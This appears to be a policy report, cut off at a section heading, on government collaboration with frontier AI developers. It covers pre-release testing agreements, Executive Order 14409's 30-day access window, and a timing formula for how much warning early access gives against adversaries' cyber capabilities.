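# Government collaboration with frontier AI developers to anticipate national security capabilities

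## Who builds frontier AI and which agencies want to see it early

Defence, intelligence and cyber defence agencies work with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, mostly before those models reach the public. The agencies mainly want to learn early whether a model can, for example, break into computer networks or help someone make a pathogen, so that they have time to prepare. The US government began testing unreleased models in 2024 under voluntary agreements with two companies, and President Trump expanded the practice's role in policy with an executive order and a memorandum in June 2026. Britain has had its own testing body since 2023.

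### Frontier models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it now. Only a few companies train such models. The American ones are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai also build strong models.

A developer makes a model by training a very large neural network to predict text and code. A training program adjusts billions of numbers in the network, called weights, to improve its predictions. Further training rewards the model for completing tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, and for behaving as the company wants. The finished weights are stored in computer files, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. Although a frontier model is very expensive to train, its files can be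 copied for almost nothing, and anyone who steals them can run the model if they have enough computing power.

Most American frontier developers keep their models' weights private and sell access through their own servers. Other companies release open-weight models, meaning they publish the weights. Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026, and the US Commerce Department's testing centre assessed it afterwards. By then anybody could download it, so the assessment could inform the government about the model but couldn't affect who had it. Others can also partly copy a closed model without access to its weights through distillation, which means asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers.

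Safeguards are measures that stop a model from using an ability to help someone who shouldn't have it. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, including programs that scan questions and answers, identity checks on customers, and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. A refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, since it may decline to write an attack program that it could write. Testers who want to measure the ability therefore often ask for a reduced-safeguard version, a copy with some or all of the refusals removed. Someone who holds the weights can usually train the refusals away without much effort and leave out the scanning programs and identity checks, so safeguards are much more effective on a closed model than on an open or stolen one.

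### Abilities nobody set out to build

Developers decide roughly what a model should be good at, but they can't choose each of its skills. OpenAI trained its 2020 model GPT-3 to continue passages of text, and its researchers then found that it could write simple programs from a plain description, although nobody had trained it for programming.

The same thing happens with abilities that matter to security agencies. A company that wants to sell a good coding assistant rewards its model for repairing faulty programs, which requires working out how a program goes wrong. An attacker trying to get into a computer system needs the same skill, and the model gets better at it whether or not anyone at the company had attackers in mind. Chemistry and biology raise a similar problem, because much of the knowledge that helps a student or a drug researcher would also help someone trying to make a weapon.

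By 2026, frontier developers expect a model that gets better at programming to get better at hacking too, even if they didn't set out to improve its hacking. But they can't tell from their training plans when the ability will become useful to a serious attacker, or how far beyond that point the next model will go. Staff find out by testing, and a test can miss an ability that appears only when the model has the right tools and enough time.

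Nuclear weapons, unlike frontier AI, began as a government project. From 1942, the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Private firms such as DuPont built and operated some of the plants, but the government paid for the work, owned the product and chose the goal. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave a government commission ownership of the material needed for bombs, and made information about weapon design secret from the moment anyone produced it. With frontier AI, investors and customers pay for the research, and the government is one customer among many. Company employees are the first to learn that a model has a dangerous ability, and the company largely decides whom to tell.

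The contrast is weaker for the years before 1942. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission at a civilian institute in Berlin in 1938, and physicists who saw that it might lead to a bomb had to write to President Roosevelt to get the government's attention. AI's position today looks more like that early period than like the Manhattan Project. Even so, a trained model is a set of files, unlike a bomb, which needed rare material and huge factories.

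### The agencies

Several parts of the US government are now involved, and their roles overlap. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect classified and military networks. It is part of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and its director also commands the military's cyber forces. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for technologists considering federal jobs, the NSA has some of the government's deepest technical talent in cyber security. Its AI Security Center works on protecting AI systems and helps the Commerce Department's testers with evaluations. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the NSA's director determines which models are "covered frontier models", those whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.

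The Commerce Department's testing centre is the developers' main point of contact on the civilian side. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for standards and measurement, and it has had three names:

- The Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023.
- Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, a date that comes from ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).
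- By 12 October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two weeks before, President Trump had signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era of "super intelligence".

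The tone changed with the first renaming. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* complained of "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". But the department still told the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyber attacks, biology and chemical weapons. The second renaming changed even less. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly the 2025 list with "SI" in place of "AI".

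The centre is small for this job. It gets $10 million a year and had no permanent leader as of November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and researches their risks. It too began in November 2023 with "Safety" in its name, which the British government changed to "Security" in February 2025. NIST lists a joint test of an unreleased model by the two centres from when both had "Safety" in their names, and another joint project from after both had dropped the word.

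The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends most civilian federal networks and advises the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. After a warning about a new cyber capability, it would have to get systems repaired across much of the country. Horizon notes that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

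The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy across the government. It has only a few dozen people, but it reportedly led much of the drafting of Executive Order 14409.

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work on nuclear weapons and have classified facilities and experts in chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The department's laboratories were also the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

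This list depends partly on which ability happened to arrive first. The Treasury had little to do with AI policy at the start of 2026, but it took on a leading role within months because a jump in cyber ability alarmed the people responsible for the banks. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects a comparable jump in biology soon, though many others doubt it. Horizon reasonably argues that such a jump would bring in a different set of offices.

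### Five degrees of collaboration

"Working with the developers" can mean anything from a software licence to a government takeover. We can divide this range into five degrees, ordered by how involved the state is in developing a model.

- Buying a finished product. An agency licenses a model that is already on the market, perhaps in a version for classified computers. It may check the model before buying, as CAISI agreed to help the government's purchasing agency do for USAi, a federal AI service. But it learns about new abilities at roughly the same time as other customers.
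- Testing before release. The developer gives government testers access to a finished or nearly finished model for a limited period, and the testers report what they find. In 2024 the American and British institutes did this with a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company has already made the main decisions about training by this stage, though it can still delay the release or add safeguards.
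- Joint research. Agency and company work on a shared problem, such as how to measure hacking ability or how to protect weights from theft, and the work need not wait for a particular release. American federal laboratories have a standard contract for research with outside partners, the cooperative research and development agreement. CAISI has signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, so the legal form is available even though OpenMined doesn't train frontier models.
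- Staff placed inside the company. Agency employees work within the developer's research, or have standing access to it, and see results and unfinished versions as they appear. The usual word for this is embedding. The US military has long stationed its own representatives at shipyards and aircraft plants, although they mostly check work that the government has ordered.
- State control of development. The government decides what to build and who may know about it, as it did in the Manhattan Project.

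This report covers testing before release, joint research and embedding. It excludes buying finished products, which gives an agency a tool but little warning. It also excludes state control, which would remove the need for collaboration because the government would already be running the research.

The scale measures depth of access separately from compulsion, because a company can volunteer deep access or be forced to provide something shallow. A government can also use its power over AI without controlling development. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, as Horizon reported, which limited who could use the model but left the company in charge of what it built.

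### From the 2023 reporting duty to June 2026

The US government first tried to get early information by requiring it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of very large models report to the Commerce Department. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations until the department set another threshold. Developers had to disclose current or planned training, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model performed in safety tests.

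This duty reached further back than a test before release, because it covered training that hadn't started. But the government received only the company's account of its own tests and got no access to the model. Those tests had no common standard when the administration began to put the duty into effect, as Boak reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024). The duty ended when Trump returned to office and revoked the order, and the arrangements since then have rested on voluntary agreements.

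- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs the order that contains the reporting duty.
- 29 January 2024: The White House AI Council meets to review the first 90 days of work under the order, as the administration prepares to enforce the duty.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign voluntary agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before release.
- 24 October 2024: Biden signs NSM-25, a memorandum on the use and governance of AI in national security.
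- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes the 2023 order on his first day back in office, and the reporting duty ends with it.
- 3 June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- July 2025: Trump's AI Action Plan gives CAISI the task of working with leading American developers.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos, a model whose cyber abilities Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls a "step function change".
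- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces testing agreements with three more developers, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which, in the summary of the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), directs agencies to harden federal systems and to work with companies on AI security.
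- 5 June 2026: Trump signs NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence that replaces NSM-25 and, in the reading of Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), puts speed of adoption ahead of cautious governance.

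## The argument for working with developers before a model is finished

Since 2024, US government testers have mostly seen new models when they were finished or nearly finished. Some people want security agencies to come in earlier, while the research is still going on. Their argument is mainly about time, and it has four premises:

1. A capability that matters to national security appears first inside a company.
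2. People outside the company can't predict well when it will appear.
3. Some defences take longer to build than the capability takes to spread after release.
4. Agencies know things about threats that the company doesn't, and the company knows things about its model that the agencies don't.

If all four hold, an agency that waits for the release will start its defence too late. Better forecasts won't solve this, and neither will leaving the work to the company. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed an early warning system for dual-use capabilities while President Biden's reporting duty was still in force. It took its definition of them from Biden's order, whose examples included helping non-experts get chemical or biological weapons and automating powerful cyber attacks.

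### Where a capability appears first

Companies have good reasons to use a new model themselves before they sell it. Frontier companies typically use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and don't release some of them at all, according to Rosen and Covino in *After Mythos*, a memo for the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the work these models do, including AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's computing infrastructure.

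A capability can exist, and be in daily use inside the company, before anyone outside can buy it. Developers rarely publish the dates, so it's hard to say how long this gap lasts. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. Companies now release models much more often, so the usual gap is probably shorter.

Two companies may also reach a new capability at almost the same time. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that British testers had seen, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An agency with early access to only one developer could therefore miss a capability when it first appears.

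### Forecasting from outside

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that there is almost no ability to forecast breakthroughs of this kind. It gives the example of an analyst in about 2015 extrapolating from past progress in predicting protein structures. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of the best predictions for the most complex proteins in a regular scientific competition rose from about 14% to 32%. On that trend, predictions nearly as good as laboratory measurements would have arrived in the 2070s. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, reached that level in 2020.

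This example is somewhat unfair to forecasters, because Generous and colleagues picked fields where AI had already produced a surprise and left out those where it disappointed people. In a more recent case from cyber security, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks. Closed models began solving parts of it a few months later. An analyst who had only the earlier scores had little to extrapolate from, because a score of zero doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding.

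Average scores across many tests are more predictable. Rosen and Covino put the doubling time of estimated model performance at four months, and an outsider who trusts the trend can reasonably expect next year's models to be much better at hacking than this year's. But a power company can't use a trend in average scores to predict when a model will be able to get through its own defences.

Company researchers can't predict that date either, but they can test a model months before anyone else. That early access is enough to justify working with them before the model is finished, if somebody runs the right test.

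### How quickly a capability spreads

Most estimates of the spread compare open-weight models with earlier closed ones. UK AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, then counted the months between an open-weight model's release and that of the earlier closed model with a similar success rate. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched models released four months earlier. UK AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models from most of 2025.

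Other estimates mostly fall between three and eight months:

- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model's cyber ability to a closed model from four months earlier, and its overall ability to one from six months earlier.
- CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind in overall ability in April 2026. UK AISI found the same model only five months behind on its short cyber tasks.
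- Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that gap for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's cyber index, in October 2026.
- AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Chinese model, released in October with its weights following in November, with an American one from June. That makes four to five months.
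- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the shortest figure. He put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on general ability.

The newer figures tend to be lower than the 2025 ones, and four to seven months seems a fair range for cyber ability at the end of 2026. These figures can still mislead in either direction. The test networks have no human defenders, so a model that does well on them may fail against a well-run company. Results also vary by task. Irregular found that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had reached the level at which closed models began to solve CyScenarioBench, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest frontier models.

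On the other hand, a foreign government may not have to wait for published weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese developer removed hacking data before releasing the weights. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attack programs and then deliberately reduced it. Presumably Moonshot could have kept a stronger version, so a state that works closely with its own developers could have an equivalent model earlier than public comparisons suggest.

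### How long defences take

There is much less evidence on preparation time than on spread, and preparation time varies enormously with the defence. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. No plausible warning from an AI company would come that far in advance.

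Developers are repairing software flaws faster, but attackers are also exploiting them faster. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. A published fix shows where the flaw was, so an attacker can work backwards from it to build an attack. The AI model GLM-5.3 built working attacks this way for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 per attack. Firefox's developers had already written the repairs, but the delay in delivering them left users exposed.

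Only some defences take longer than four months to put in place. A browser maker can probably repair a single known flaw well within that time, but replacing old control systems in power stations takes much longer because operators have to schedule shutdowns and buy equipment. Protecting model weights against theft by a foreign state could take years, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

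### What each side knows

CSET's article on preparedness concentrates on work the government is especially well placed to do. Intelligence agencies know which foreign groups are trying to break into AI companies, and the NSA has long experience protecting systems from them. National laboratories can test models against classified data on chemical and biological weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads, already evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

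The companies know what their models can do, what they were training when an ability appeared, and how customers try to misuse the models. CSET writes that critical information about frontier capabilities is "siloed in private companies".

The argument is probably strongest for nuclear weapons. Few company employees can legally see the weapon designs they would need to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. Private firms have a great deal of cyber security expertise, and some, such as Irregular, test models commercially. An agency can still add knowledge of an adversary's targets and methods, but CSET concedes that some of this intelligence is too sensitive to share because it would reveal sources or collection methods. In such cases the company may have to bring the model to the agency.

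### The timing as a formula

Suppose that a capability first exists in a company's laboratory on date t<sub>0</sub>, that the company releases the model on date t<sub>r</sub>, and that an adversary has an equivalent on date t<sub>a</sub>. Let p be the preparation time, meaning how long the agency needs to build its defence. Let d be the delay between t<sub>0</sub> and the day an agency with early access learns of the capability. The spare time is what remains between the completion of the defence and the adversary's arrival:

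- Spare time without early access = t<sub>a</sub> − t<sub>r</sub> − p
- Spare time with early access = t<sub>a</sub> − t<sub>0</sub> − d − p
- Gain from early access = t<sub>r</sub> − t<sub>0</sub> − d

The gain doesn't depend on t<sub>a</sub> or p. How far China is behind doesn't affect how many days early access adds, but it helps determine whether those days are enough. The delay d includes the time it takes for somebody to run a test that reveals the capability, for the company to tell the agency, and for agency staff to check the result if they want to. If d is longer than the time from t<sub>0</sub> to release, the gain is zero, because the agency can use the released model.

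For an example, assume the following:

- The capability first exists on day 0, and the company releases the model on day 120.
- An adversary has an equivalent on day 270, which is five months after release and within UK AISI's range.
- An agency without early access learns of the capability on the day of release.
- An agency with access 30 days before release learns of it on day 90.
- An agency with access from the middle of research learns of it on day 20, because its staff and the company need 20 days to notice and confirm it.

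The table gives the spare time, in days, for three defences. A negative number means the adversary arrives before the defence is ready.

| When the agency learns | Warning time | p = 120 | p = 200 | p = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release (day 120) | 150 | +30 | −50 | −150 |
| 30 days before release (day 90) | 180 | +60 | −20 | −120 |
| During research (day 20) | 250 | +130 | +50 | −50 |

With these numbers, an agency that needs less than 150 days to prepare a defence can wait for the release. Access 30 days before release makes the difference only for defences that take 150 to 180 days, and those that take 180 to 250 days need access during research. Neither is enough for defences that take longer, but access during research may still help. If a defence takes 300 days, the country would be exposed for 50 days instead of 150. But 100 days hardly matter for a warhead change that takes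 ten years. The government has to start work like that based on a forecast, or build systems that it can change more quickly.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the adversary needs only Raschka's 93 days after release, the 200-day defence finishes a week too late even with access during research. The time between t<sub>0</sub> and release matters even more for the choice between the two kinds of access, and it has the least public evidence of any of the assumptions. If that time were 40 days instead of 120, access during research would gain only 20 days, which is no better than a test a month before release.

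The formula treats t<sub>a</sub> as fixed, although the company and the agency can both affect it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. If rivals rely on distillation, they can't start copying in earnest until they can use the model, so a later or more restricted release would delay t<sub>a</sub>. But a spy who stole the weights from the laboratory could bring t<sub>a</sub> forward to before the release, and an agency that waited for the release would then learn of the capability after the adversary did.

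### Who makes the case

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, starts from this danger of theft, warning that Chinese hackers could come to know more about advanced American models than US national security leaders do. It argues that the government should learn about internal models, including those a company never plans to release, mainly to help protect them.

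CSET asks less of the companies. Most of the measures it proposes use existing powers and build on the voluntary safety plans that developers already have. It suggests that a body such as CAISI could receive sensitive reports of new capabilities and pass them to an agency able to respond, such as the Department of Homeland Security. It also wants more public disclosure, required by law if necessary, which would also warn people outside the government.

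Rosen and Covino point out that existing test agreements appear to cover only models that a company intends to release, and so may miss the most powerful ones. They want CAISI to negotiate agreements to evaluate internal models. In the formula, this would move the agency's first evaluation from shortly before t<sub>r</sub> towards t<sub>0</sub>. They also want intelligence officials to set warning signs in advance and tie them to particular responses, such as stronger export controls or more money for automated defence.

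Generous and colleagues would have the government do much of the exploring itself. They propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility where AI agents would search for new weapons and for weaknesses in American defences. They reason that an adversary who can easily check answers can tolerate thousands of failed attempts, because one success is enough. No existing theory predicts what such a search would find, so they think the laboratories have to run one. They call this the best hope of early insight during the "critical window between creation of powerful AI and its widespread proliferation". A laboratory could do much of this with models already on the market, but part of that window would have passed by the time those models were released.

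The idea has also reached official policy, in a very general form. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models and that they plan for potential concerns, "including through consultation with frontier AI model developers". "Consultation" could mean an occasional meeting or permanent access. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that the White House framework is a non-binding list of recommendations to Congress, contains no directives for the executive branch and doesn't focus much on frontier risks.

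A month later, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, Kertai and Castro developed the White House's sentence into a more specific plan in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*. They call for joint environments where agencies and developers would test models on realistic cyber attacks, and for shared threat intelligence that would give agencies early insight into new techniques.

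None of these papers proposes placing agency staff on a company's research teams. Rosen and Covino come closest by proposing regular evaluation of internal models, which would give an agency much of the same information. The case for embedding staff depends on how much time before release an agency would otherwise lose, and on whether its staff would notice a capability sooner than the company's testers.

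### Would public models give enough warning?

A sceptic could say that commercial releases already give agencies the warning they need. A closed American model usually comes out months before an open-weight equivalent, and UK AISI itself treats that gap as advance notice for defenders. Any agency can buy access to the closed model on the day it is released. Under the formula, an agency that needs three months to prepare its defence has no need to see the model before then.

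This is right for defences that can be put in place quickly, but the public can't always see a model's full ability. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that ordinary customers couldn't get, with the scanning programs and other safeguards outside the model switched off. That is a reason for governments to work with developers, though not necessarily before release. Models that companies keep to themselves are a better reason to start early, because there is no release date to wait for.

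The sceptic can also argue that if everybody expects models to keep getting better at hacking, the government could start repairing its systems without waiting for a particular model. I have no good answer to this argument when it comes to general repairs.

 Early access helps more with priorities, since a test on a real model can show which kinds of system it breaks into first.

### Would anyone act on the warning?

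The formula assumes that an agency starts work on the day it learns of a capability. If officials spend 60 days deciding what to do, they lose 60 days of warning. In the example, the 200-day defence would then be late even with access during research.

Generous and colleagues give reasons to expect such delays. They write that governments have historically been very reluctant to spend money on threats that may never materialise, and admit that the national laboratories have not yet warned effectively about this one. A secret warning may be harder to act on than a public one, because most of the people who run hospitals and power grids can't see it.

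Events in 2026 also suggest that a lack of information was only part of the problem. The jump in cyber ability was public knowledge from April, and a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", came in October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites reports that emergency responders were under strain, though he reads this as a sign that the system was working. When too few people are available to make repairs, telling them about the flaws a few months earlier helps only if the government uses those months to add staff or to fix the most important systems first.

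Rosen and Covino's proposal to agree on responses in advance is a partial remedy, since officials would have less to decide when the warning came. Funding repairs could be another. An agency with a fixed budget might get more protection from a larger repair team than from earlier access to models, especially where understaffing slows the defence.

### Would more people who know mean more leaks?

Every additional person and computer system with access gives spies another way in. The companies already have trouble protecting their secrets. The Cipher Brief lists a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed details of its AI designs, and the case of a former Google employee charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. Governments are vulnerable too, and the same article mentions a Chinese breach of the US State Department.

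The risk of leaks is a stronger objection to giving an agency a model's weights than to giving it test results. If an agency receives only test results, a spy there might learn that a capability exists and roughly how the company achieved it. This could help a rival choose its research, but the rival would still have to train a model. Leaked weights would give the rival the capability at once. Agencies can get most of the warning about new capabilities without holding a copy of the weights.

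The example also shows when early access is worth the risk of a leak. If a defence takes 120 days, the agency has enough time after release, and early access would add little except that risk. If it takes 200 days, the agency can finish in time only with access during research, so a small risk of a leak may be acceptable. CSET raises a separate concern that too much government secrecy about such knowledge could create mistrust abroad and prevent people outside the government from responding.

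### Do companies want this for their own reasons?

Developers have asked for closer ties. CSET quotes their calls for President Trump to "streamline industry engagement with national security departments and agencies". Giving officials early access to a model could help its developer win government contracts, because officials who have worked with it for months will know it better than they know competing models. Kertai and Castro's plan includes a one-time $500 million matching credit programme for using frontier models to find and repair software flaws, and some of that money would presumably go to the developers.

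Cooperation may also help companies avoid regulation, because a company can cite the access it gives the government as evidence that it doesn't need binding rules. The White House's framework recommends consulting developers, and it also asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. CSET similarly says that voluntary best practices could help shield American companies from regulation abroad.

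None of this changes the dates in the formula, and a company can give a useful warning for selfish reasons. But its motives affect what it is likely to show. A developer that wants contracts has a reason to present impressive abilities early, and much less reason to report failed safeguards or the possible theft of its weights. An agency that depends on the company's goodwill may also hesitate to pass on bad news. Access would be more convincing evidence of cooperation if it covered models the company doesn't plan to sell and the agency could report findings that might delay a release.

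## The terms on which governments get access

No federal law entitles an American agency to see a model before its release, so the terms of access are set by agreements with individual companies and, from June 2026, by an executive order that invites developers to cooperate. The companies and the government have kept most of the detailed terms private, so outsiders have to piece them together from press releases, the text of the order and accounts by people who attended briefings.

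### Agreements with the testing centre

NIST (2024) announced the first two agreements on 29 August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, access to major new models before and after their public release. They also agreed to joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks, and the institute's staff planned to suggest safety improvements in return. The announcement included no minimum period of access and no definition of a "major" model, which left the companies considerable discretion. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements also didn't provide for telling the public about the tests or include every frontier developer.

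Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding (MOU), which records what two parties intend to do and normally can't be enforced in court. By May 2026 both companies had renegotiated theirs. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said the "ongoing" partnerships "reflect updated MOUs". The stated reason was to align them with Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. Neither the original nor the updated agreements are public, so it's hard to tell whether the companies now give more access or whether only the stated purpose changed.

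The agreements of 5 May 2026 added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and what NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* calls "targeted research". The same announcement gives some idea of how the access works in practice:

- CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total appears to include assessments after release, so the number done beforehand is unknown.
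- Developers "frequently" supply reduced-safeguard versions. That describes a habit, and the announcement doesn't say that the agreements require it.
- The agreements allow for testing in classified settings.
- Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that CAISI convenes.

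TRAINS benefits both developers and the government, because a developer deals with one civilian office while specialists in nuclear weapons or computer intrusion can still examine its model. However, more people handle the company's secrets. The only consequence of a bad result that NIST mentions is "voluntary product improvements", so a developer seems free to release a model without fixing the problems testers found.

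### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers early access. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to work with other offices to produce a voluntary framework for developers and a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities.

The NSA's director uses the measurements to decide whether a model passes the threshold for coverage, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. The threshold is based only on cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. CAISI could still test that model for biological risks under its own agreements. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and the law firm Ropes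 & Gray warns that a company may not know in advance whether its model will qualify.

Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model "under development" is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

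For the second item, the order counts the 30 days back from the date the first outside partners get the model. Press reports often count them back from public release, which is later. Suppose, in the example from the previous section, that the company gives the model to banks and power companies on day 90 and to the public on day 120. The government's access could then start on day 60. An agency that learned of the capability that day would have 210 days before the adversary caught up on day 270, and could finish the 200-day defence with ten days to spare. If access instead started 30 days before public release, on day 90, the agency would finish 20 days late.

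But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered five days would still comply with the order. The period is also counted back from the date a developer plans to release a model to partners, and the models Rosen and Covino were worried about, which a company builds purely for its own use, have no such date.

Choosing partners jointly with the government affects the developer's business more than the testing does. Early customers get a head start, and picking them is normally a commercial decision. Ropes & Gray expects the arrangement could create a tier of favoured companies. The order has no rule for settling disagreements between the developer and the government over which partners to include.

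The order requires "appropriate" terms for confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, and leaves their content to the framework. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks the model. The terms on use may matter most to a developer, because an agency that tests whether a model can break into networks might also want to use it for that purpose, and the order doesn't settle whether this is allowed.

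The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company can't sue under it over a leak. A separate criminal law forbids federal employees to disclose trade secrets, but a prosecution wouldn't undo the damage. The Congressional Research Service also points out that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's design and training data.

The final clause of section 3 states that the section does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3. A later section preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export controls.

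### How 90 days became 30

The first version of the order asked for much more. Axios' *Scoop* (20 May 2026) described a draft under which developers would share models with the government at least 90 days before public release and also give some critical infrastructure providers access. According to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, the order would also ask developers to keep officials updated on upcoming models and offer access to their infrastructure.

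Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. According to the lobbying firm BGR, he rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). Some industry officials had wanted to cut the period to 14 days. Trump signed the revised order privately on 2 June, with a period of up to 30 days.

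Reports differ on what he cut. BGR describes the draft as allowing *up to* 90 days, while Axios reported *at least* 90. If Axios was right, a minimum became a maximum, which is a bigger concession than the loss of 60 days. The starting point may also have moved from public release to partner release, which would give the government back a little of what it lost.

Developers' objection to 90 days is understandable. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind on cyber ability, so a company that held back a finished model for three months could lose most of its lead. A developer loses less time if government testing runs alongside its own, and may lose none if it plans for that testing.

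BGR found only one other notable change, a bigger role for the Commerce Secretary. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war", because Trump then signed practically the same document.

### The unpublished framework

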